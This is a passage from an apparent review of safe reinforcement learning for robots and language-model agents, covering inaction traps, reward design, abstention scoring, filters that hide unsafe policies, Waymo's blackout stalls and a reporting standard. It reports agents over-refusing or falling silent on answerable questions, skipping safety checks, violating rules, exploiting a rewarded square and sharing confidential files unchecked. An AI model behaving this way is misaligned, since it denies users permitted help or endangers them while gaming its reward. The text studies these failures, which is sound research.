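The four rules worked best on tasks that the agent could learn to solve. On system-administration and customer-service exercises, agents trained on outcomes alone succeeded but broke a rule in nearly every attempt. Agents trained with the penalties and credits broke no rules in almost all attempts, still had a high success rate and took about as many actions.

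Li and Shi also used a harder test, TerminalBench, in which an agent completes tasks by running real shell commands in an isolated container. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with each kind of reward.

| Measure | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |

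The penalised agent committed about 0.05 violations per productive action, compared with about 0.9 for the other agent, so doing less does not explain why it was safer. But both agents failed most tasks, and the difference in their success rates is within the noise. The test therefore cannot show whether the penalty would make a capable agent less successful.

An agent can also become more active without making progress. On a set of software bugs that an 8-billion-parameter model could not fix, the model took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt after training on outcomes alone. With penalties and credits, it took 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because the credits rewarded such actions. It still fixed essentially none of the bugs.

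### A step the agent never tries

In one of Li and Shi's tasks, the agent has to write to a protected file, but it must first read an access-control file and request permission. If it skips either step, the system reports that the write succeeded but changes nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the rule was in its instructions.

GRPO, DAPO and a version with credit for each correct step all ended at zero success on this task, because the agent never took the step that would have earned the credit. Training with a single demonstration, which Li and Shi generated from the rules, raised success to 100% on new versions of the task. The failure resembles that of robots that lack examples of success, but unlike those robots, the agent could already read a file and make a request, and had only to learn to do so here.

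### Silence on questions a model can answer

Models can fall into the trap even on tasks they have mastered. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a scoring rule meant to discourage models from making things up. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and declining to answer earns zero. A perfectly rational model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded

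$$t^* = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 4.5$, the threshold is 82%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. It gains an average of 0.45 points per question on the first half and loses 2.85 on the second, so answering everything loses 1.2 points per question overall. The model would score best by answering only the first half. But if it separates the two kinds of question poorly, training lowers its general tendency to answer, and it stops answering either kind.

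Developers usually add a term that holds a model close to its starting behaviour, and they might expect it to stop this drift. Che and colleagues show why it can fail. Let $p$ be the probability of answering, $v$ the log-odds of answering and $v_0$ the log-odds before training. Let $m$ be the expected gain from answering and $\beta$ the strength of the pull towards the starting point. For a single question, the gradient is

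$$p(1-p)\,\big[m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big].$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies both the reward and the pull. It is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.01$ than at $p = 0.5$, so a model that has nearly stopped answering gets almost no push to start again. In one test, the rule made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve, and did so within ten training steps.

Group-relative training also distorts the penalty for wrong answers. When only one of the $G$ attempts in a group gives an answer, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$ if the answer is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The effective penalty is therefore 1, and the confidence threshold for answering is 50%, even if the designers chose 82%. Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer during training and report its confidence. Developers score how accurate that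 confidence is, and withhold low-confidence answers only after training. The model keeps producing answers to learn from, and in the experiments it answered more questions, more accurately, than under the penalty rule.

### Multiplying completion by safety

Another way to avoid the trap is to change how the two objectives combine. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. Some of their tasks contain a hazard that the agent can avoid, such as a fake login page. For these they define the reward of an attempt as

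$$r = r_c \times r_s,$$

where $r_c$ measures task completion from 0 to 1. The safety term $r_s$ is 1 if the agent never triggered the hazard and 0 if it did so at any step. Completing the task safely earns full marks, while abandoning it earns nothing, and so does completing it unsafely.

Since no attempt can score below zero, an agent never does better by stopping than by trying. This removes the incentive to do nothing, but it also means that a reckless attempt scores no worse than quitting. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing safely and a 90% chance of leaking a password would score better on average by going ahead. The formula therefore suits hazards that the agent can learn to avoid, but is a poor fit for severe harm that it can't avoid. Kang and colleagues handle harmful requests separately, with examples of refusal.

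They used the product as the standard for selecting demonstrations, not as a reward for trial and error. From 914 tasks with a hazard, they kept 460 recordings in which the agent recognised the danger and still finished the task. The later reinforcement learning rewarded only completion, on tasks with no added hazard. The table compares models trained on different mixtures of demonstrations for the same number of steps. Task success was measured on ordinary desktop tasks, and the last column on harmless-sounding instructions that lead to harm in context.

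| Demonstrations | Task success | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Most of the gain in safety came from 81 refusals. Adding more refusals in place of safe continuations lowered task success by 6.5 points and avoided almost no additional harm. An agent also gets credit for avoiding harm when it merely fails, so the harm-avoidance score does not measure how often the agents found a safe way to finish. Reinforcement learning then raised task success from 49.7% to 54.2% and lowered harm avoidance by two points.

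### When average reward makes agents bolder

Training can also remove caution. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeTask, a set of 1,295 harmless requests that carry a hidden hazard in about 12% of attempts. The agent can act at once or first check that acting is safe, but each check slightly reduces its reward.

Suppose acting at once normally earns 1 point and checking first earns 0.9. In 4% of attempts a hazard is present, and acting at once then causes a disaster worth −1. Acting at once earns an average of

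$$0.96 \times 1 + 0.04 \times (-1) = 0.92,$$

so an agent that maximises average reward learns to skip the check. The table shows how often three models caused harm when the hazard was present, and how often they completed the task when it was absent.

| Model | Harm before training | Harm, GRPO | Harm, TAP | Completion, GRPO | Completion, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
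| OLMo 3 7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% | 99.5% | 94.8% |

A larger penalty could make checking the better choice on average without teaching the model to check. If the penalty for the disaster were 4 points, acting at once would average 0.80, less than checking. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so beyond a certain size the penalty hardly changes the update. Also, 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no hazard, and in those groups checking only reduces the reward. When Dong and colleagues multiplied every negative reward by eight, the three models still caused harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous attempts.

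Their method, TAP, keeps the standardised rewards $z_i$ but gives the worst attempts far more weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G\,w_i.$$

The agent also earns a low reward if it refuses or gives up, so it cannot avoid a low reward by doing less. On a second benchmark, Qwen3 8B learned to ask permission in almost every attempt, caused no harm and completed 95% of the tasks. The SafeTask results are much weaker, since even with TAP the models did harm in more than half of the hazardous attempts.

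These agents, like the passive ones, learned the behavior that scored best. In the corridor of ten cells, that was standing still, because success was very rare and penalties were common. Acting at once scored best on SafeTask, where disasters were rare and the models completed 88% to 97% of hazard-free tasks even before training.

### Agents that may quit

Stopping is sometimes the right decision. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Without an option to quit, the agent sent the money to the first address. When told only that it could quit, it noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money. When it was required to quit if it could not rule out harm, it stopped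 and asked which address to use.

Across all 12 models, these stricter instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The optional version raised safety by only 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 while its helpfulness barely changed. Several of the open models almost never quit, whatever the instructions.

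The tiny loss of helpfulness probably understates how much is lost by stopping. The tasks deliberately leave out information, and the simulator is meant to make things go wrong, so quitting is right far more often than it would be in everyday use. The scoring also matters, because Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that the benchmark's original helpfulness score essentially measures whether the agent completed the task safely. He removed the score's references to safety and trained four open models in various ways. Training methods that raised safety more also lowered helpfulness more, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation.

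An agent also has to stop at the right moment. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and decline or query the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents declined only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before discovering that they could not book the replacement.

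### Robots, assistants and agents compared

| | Robots | Chat assistants | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Filters and penalties during training | Refusal examples applied too widely | Penalties, refusal training, instructions to quit |
| Kind of reward | Often only for completing the task | A rating for each answer | Often only for completing the task |
| Skill beforehand | None without demonstrations | Usually present | Single steps usually present, the right sequence not always |
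| Cost of a safe stop | Lost time, if the robot can rest safely | One unanswered request | Anything from a short delay to a half-finished, irreversible change |
| Remedies that worked | Permissive filters, demonstrations of detours | Harmless examples with similar wording | Outcome reward with paired penalties and credits, demonstrations of hidden steps |

Language-model agents differ from robots first in how they explore. An untrained robot moves at random and rarely finds a reward, whereas a language model often finds one immediately and settles for it. In a boat-race game, Çağatan and Zhao's models stepped back and forth over one rewarded square and never completed a lap. Çağatan and Zhao tried standard ways of encouraging exploration in this and similar tasks, but a prompt to question the obvious move only delayed the problem, and extra randomness either changed nothing or made the output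 incoherent. The novelty bonus that freed Chen and Liu's simulated vehicle might therefore do little for an agent that finds a reward early and settles for it.

Agents also start with a bias toward action. All 19 open models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. If a designer only loosens their restrictions, as one might for a hovering robot, the problem is likely to get worse.

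A language-model agent also doesn't always have a safe way to stop. Many robot safety filters can fall back on braking, but the traveller with the cancelled flight is worse off if the agent stops there. One of the benchmark's tasks is to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe responses.

When a filter stops a robot arm in front of an obstacle, the task makes no progress. A language-model agent can instead ask the user a question, and a good question moves the task forward without risking anything. In Plaut's scoring, an agent that refuses outright typically gets 3 out of 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while one that points out what is missing and offers clear options gets 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

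## When a passive policy hides unsafe behaviour

A robot that never moves has no collisions, so its accident record looks as good as a careful robot's. A low collision count can therefore mislead. The policy may never reach the situations in which it would be dangerous. It may keep proposing dangerous actions and stay safe only because a filter blocks them. Standing still may also cause harm that the safety rule does not cover.

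### Policies that never reach the danger

The risk of an accident in one attempt is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{reaches the hazard}) \times P(\text{accident} \mid \text{reaches the hazard}).$$

A passive policy keeps the first factor small, but that doesn't show that the second is small too. If an arm makes 1,000 attempts without a collision, its risk per attempt is probably below 0.3%, by the $3/n$ rule used earlier. But if it came near the obstacle in only ten of those attempts, only those ten safe passes show how it behaves there. An arm with a 26% risk of collision per encounter would still make ten safe passes in a row about one time in 20.

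Distance matters in the same way. A robot that incurs 2 units of safety cost over 10 metres has a lower total than one that incurs 10 units over 100 metres, but it is twice as dangerous per metre (0.2 units compared with 0.1).

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found this problem in simulated racing. Their cars drove on a walled track with 200 barriers and seven stages, and the constrained algorithms had a cost budget of 25 per episode. No car completed a stage in 1,000 test episodes. Across six training methods, average cost correlated with both path length (0.978) and net progress (0.991).

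The table shows five of the six methods. The image bonus uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description, to reward views that match descriptions of good driving. The full method also weights the bonus by a confidence measure. The last two columns give average cost divided by average distance.

| Method | Cost | Path length | Cost per unit of path | Cost per unit of progress |
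|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 342.0 | 5.69 | 60.1 | 149 |
| Adjustable penalty | 85.8 | 3.47 | 24.7 | 82 |
| CPO | 38.9 | 2.23 | 17.4 | 73 |
| Adjustable penalty, image bonus | 21.6 | 1.91 | 11.3 | 38 |
| Full method | 15.7 | 2.31 | 6.8 | 40 |

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflects less movement. The table supports this only in part. PPO's cars drove about 2.5 times as far as the full method's cars but had 22 times the cost, so distance alone can't explain the gap. However, barriers are about ten times as common near the checkpoints as elsewhere, so a car that gets further may also meet more of them per metre, and dividing cost by distance does not correct for that.

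The ranking also depends on whether cost is divided by distance driven or by net progress. The full method had 27% less total cost than the image bonus without confidence weighting, but about the same cost per unit of progress. Its cars covered more distance but made less progress along the track. Net progress is the better divisor, since a car can lower its cost per metre driven by going back and forth on an empty stretch. The costs per unit of progress were 38 and 40, and with two training runs for one method and five for the other, that difference is not meaningful.

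Some of the constrained learners would have passed a test based only on the budget. Three of them, including CPO and a version of the adjustable penalty with different settings, ended training with average costs between 20.9 and 23.0 and returns between 0.13 and 0.24. Tetteh and Fleming classify low cost with a return near zero as degenerate behaviour rather than evidence of safe driving.

Another test, in dense simulated traffic, used ten training runs and 500 test episodes for each method. An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100, four times the budget. The catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% with the adjustable penalty alone to 19.4% with the full method. But 28.6% of the full method's episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, and most of these idle episodes came from two training runs.

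Without the idle episodes, the baseline has 158 catastrophes in 474 episodes (33%) and the full method has 97 in 357 (27%), so the gap shrinks from 12 percentage points to 6. This suggests that inactivity could account for about half of the apparent gain. The calculation is rough and not a fair estimate of the true effect, because the idle cars might have done better or worse than the others if they had driven.

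Other results are also evidence against reading the drop as better driving. The image scores were supposed to signal approaching collisions to the learner, but none of them rose before collisions on the racing track, and Tetteh and Fleming did not check this in traffic. When they trained the full method again with the same settings, the catastrophe rate in dense traffic was 8.2 points higher. In light traffic, the full method raised the rate from 14.0% to 32.7%.

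Language-model agents can avoid danger through incompetence too. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks in a sandbox with a working browser, file system, terminal and messaging tool. In many tasks, an agent reaches the risky part only after completing an ordinary first step. In one, GPT-4o sometimes failed to log in and so could not download a confidential document. When it did log in, it shared the document without checking whether it was allowed to.

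Between 35% and 49% of tasks failed before the agent reached the risky step. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore calculated the rate of unsafe behaviour only over the remaining tasks. The last column of the table shows what that rate would have been if they had counted early failures as safe.

| Model | Failed before the risk | Unsafe, of tasks that reached it | Unsafe, of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
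| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.1% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 41.2% |

Among tasks where the model reached the risk, DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe ten percentage points more often than GPT-5. It looks slightly safer over all tasks only because it so often failed before reaching the risk.

Failure is hard to distinguish from caution. A program that inspects the final state of the files finds no damage in either case, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read the record of each attempt. Two human experts then checked a sample of GPT-4o's attempts. They classified 20.7% as early failures and 71.7% as unsafe, while GPT-4.1's figures were 42.4% and 35.9%. GPT-4.1 had often treated a login error or a failed command as the end of the attempt, although the agent had recovered and gone on to the risky step. The unsafe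 rates in the table are therefore probably too low.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues expect failures early in a task to become rarer as models improve. All seven models are well behind current ones. An agent that gets better at logging in and finding files, but no better at judging what it may do with them, will cause more harm than one would expect from its earlier record.

### Policies that are safe only behind a filter

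When a robot arm hovers at the edge of its safety filter's margin, its policy may be proposing to drive into the obstacle at every step, with the filter blocking each attempt. The collision count is zero whether or not this is happening, so it can only be detected by testing the policy without the filter or by recording the actions it proposes.

In the *CBF-RL* navigation experiment described earlier, the policy trained with only a filter did worse once the filter was removed (38.7% success) than the policy trained with no safety measure (51.4%). Training with the filter had left the policy less able to avoid obstacles by itself than training without one.

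Action aliasing explains why: the policy earned the reward for the corrected movement, so it had no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. The safety penalty supplies that reason. For a robot whose action $a$ is a velocity, it has the form

$$r_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = \min\!\big(\nabla h(s)^\top a + \alpha h(s),\, 0\big) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a - \phi(s,a)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1,$$

multiplied by a weight. The first term is negative when the proposal approaches the boundary faster than the barrier condition permits, and it grows with the excess. The exponential and the −1 together cost nothing if the filter leaves the action alone, and at most one point, before weighting, if the filter changes it greatly. The constant $\sigma$ sets how large a correction counts as great.

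In tests without a filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did less than one percentage point better than the one trained with the penalty alone, so almost all of its ability to work without a filter came from the penalty. The training filter helped more when random disturbances pushed the robot off course. In those tests, also without a filter, the policy trained with both succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

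The same training method also worked on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with no filter running. The robot walked round obstacles even when its operator's command would have taken it into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, where the robot's feet caught under a policy trained without the safety terms. These were demonstrations rather than counted trials, so they give no failure rate.

An earlier study also found policies that depended on their filter, but its penalties helped much less. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play the computer game Snake with two players. Each player tries to eat all its own apples first or to make the other snake crash. A shield blocked moves that were too likely to end in a collision. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won after training.

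| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

The four agents finished within 19 wins of one another with the shield on, but 172 wins separated the best from the worst without it. Anyone who tested them only with the shield would have concluded that they had learned equally well.

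The agent trained without a shield learned from its many crashes. A shielded agent never crashed, so it had no experience of what the blocked moves could lead to. Könighofer and colleagues subtracted 100 points for every blocked move, but this recovered less than half of the lost wins. They suggest that the connection was harder to learn because the penalty applied to moves that might lead to a crash later. The penalty in *CBF-RL* may have worked better partly because it grew with the danger of the proposed action, whereas theirs was the same for every blocked move.

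The pattern also holds for policies that learn by imitation. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the policy had no collisions with its safety filter on, but without the filter it avoided collisions in as few as 35% of trials, even after training on demonstrations of detours.

Depending on a filter is acceptable if the filter always runs, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a shield has to stay on after training. But the robot is then only as safe as the filter, which can fail when a sensor breaks, an object is missing from its model or the robot slips in a way the model does not predict. *CBF-RL* cites noisy position estimates as a reason not to rely on a filter on a real humanoid. Operators need to know how the robot would behave when the filter fails, and they can't learn that from its record with a working filter.

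### When stopping does the harm

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to the company's statement in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

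SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's fleet in the city at about 1,000, so SFCTA's figure may count stalls rather than cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

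These cars could already drive, had done so for years, and stopped because they were designed to wait for help, so they were not in the inaction trap. But while they stood still they fit the definition of a passive policy, and a count of collisions would record none of the harm. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights. That may be true of the traffic in general, but it does not explain why an ambulance was stopped behind a stationary taxi.

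The blackout was an extreme case of a known problem. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that San Francisco officials had documented dozens of unexpected stops by driverless cars before August 2023. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police, firefighters and ambulances (NHTSA, 2026). It called the failure to handle emergency scenes a functional insufficiency and said these scenes are not rare edge cases.

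The regulator's examples also include cars that drove into active emergency scenes. Making the cars less cautious would therefore fix one kind of failure but could worsen the other. In both kinds, the car did not recognise that it was in an emergency, where the usual choice between going and waiting no longer applied.

California has since made one form of inaction a violation. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. From 2028, companies face fines of up to $10,000 when their cars obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The time limit makes harmful waiting as easy to count as a collision, although a much shorter delay to an ambulance can be fatal.

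### When stopping is the right fallback

Stopping is still often the best thing a robot can do. A stationary car does not run anyone over, and braking does not require the robot to understand what it sees. Suppose that carrying on would cause a collision with probability $q$ and that the collision would do harm $C$. Standing still does harm $b$ per minute, and the robot has to wait $T$ minutes before it can move again. Stopping is then better if

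$$qC > bT.$$

For an arm above a table or a taxi in an empty side street, $b$ is close to zero, so the machine should stop at the slightest doubt. In front of a fire station, $b$ is high, and the taxi should stop only if it is likely to hit something or can expect to move again within moments. Könighofer and colleagues apply this test to their own method, which they recommend only where it is acceptable to wait while the shield finishes its calculations.

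The waiting time also depends on how many other robots have stopped. If $N$ cars ask for help at once and $m$ members of staff need $\tau$ minutes for each request, the last car waits about

$$T = \frac{N\tau}{m}.$$

If 50 remote staff each need two minutes per request, they can answer 50 cars within two minutes, but if 1,500 cars ask at once, the last one waits an hour. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car. They show why a fallback that is sensible for one car can fail for a fleet. Testing a single car would not reveal the problem, because it arises when many cars become uncertain for the same reason at the same time.

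During the blackout, according to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, which reduces $b$. It then planned an update to let them cross dark intersections more decisively, which would reduce $T$ because fewer cars would request help. The update may also raise $q$, so it has to be judged by collisions as well as stalls. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should also demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. The power cut also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios, and $T$ has no limit for a car that cannot reach its remote staff.

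### A reporting standard

Four measurements would expose most of these problems, provided that researchers publish them together.

A passive policy has a **safe success rate** of zero, even if it never violates a safety rule. If standing still can cause harm, the safety rule should cover it too, for example by counting it as a violation to block an ambulance.

To measure safety cost per unit of progress, researchers should divide total cost by total net progress along a safe route rather than average the ratios of individual attempts, because an attempt that makes no progress has no meaningful ratio. If total progress is close to zero, they should say so instead of reporting a rate. For a language-model agent, progress can be the number of subtasks completed. Reporting how many attempts reached the hazard also helps, because hazards are seldom spread evenly.

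The **override rate** is the share of steps at which the filter changed the proposed action. It needs to be broken down by place, because Tabbara and colleagues' robot arm failed often even though its filter intervened in fewer than 9% of steps. A low rate is a good sign only if the robot also does its task, because a motionless robot needs no overrides.

**A simulated test without the filter.** Researchers should repeat the first two measurements with the filter off, in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody.

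The table applies the standard to four hypothetical arms that must carry a sponge past an obstacle. With the filter on, none of them hits the obstacle.

| Arm | Safe success, filter on | Override rate | Collisions, filter off | Safe success, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays still | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pushes against the filter | 0% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| Relies on the filter | 90% | 15% | 60% | 35% |
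| Has learned the detour | 90% | 1% | 3% | 88% |

All four arms have the same violation rate. Safe success separates the two working arms from the two idle ones. The override rate shows which of the idle arms would hit the obstacle if its filter failed, and testing without the filter shows the same for the working arms.

The test's simulator may leave out the sensor faults and slips that make a filter fail in reality. On a real robot, researchers can safely get some of the same information by recording each proposed action next to the one the filter allowed. They can then work out how close each blocked action would have brought the robot to an obstacle. This estimate covers only the next step, because an unfiltered action would have left the robot somewhere else, and it might then have corrected itself.
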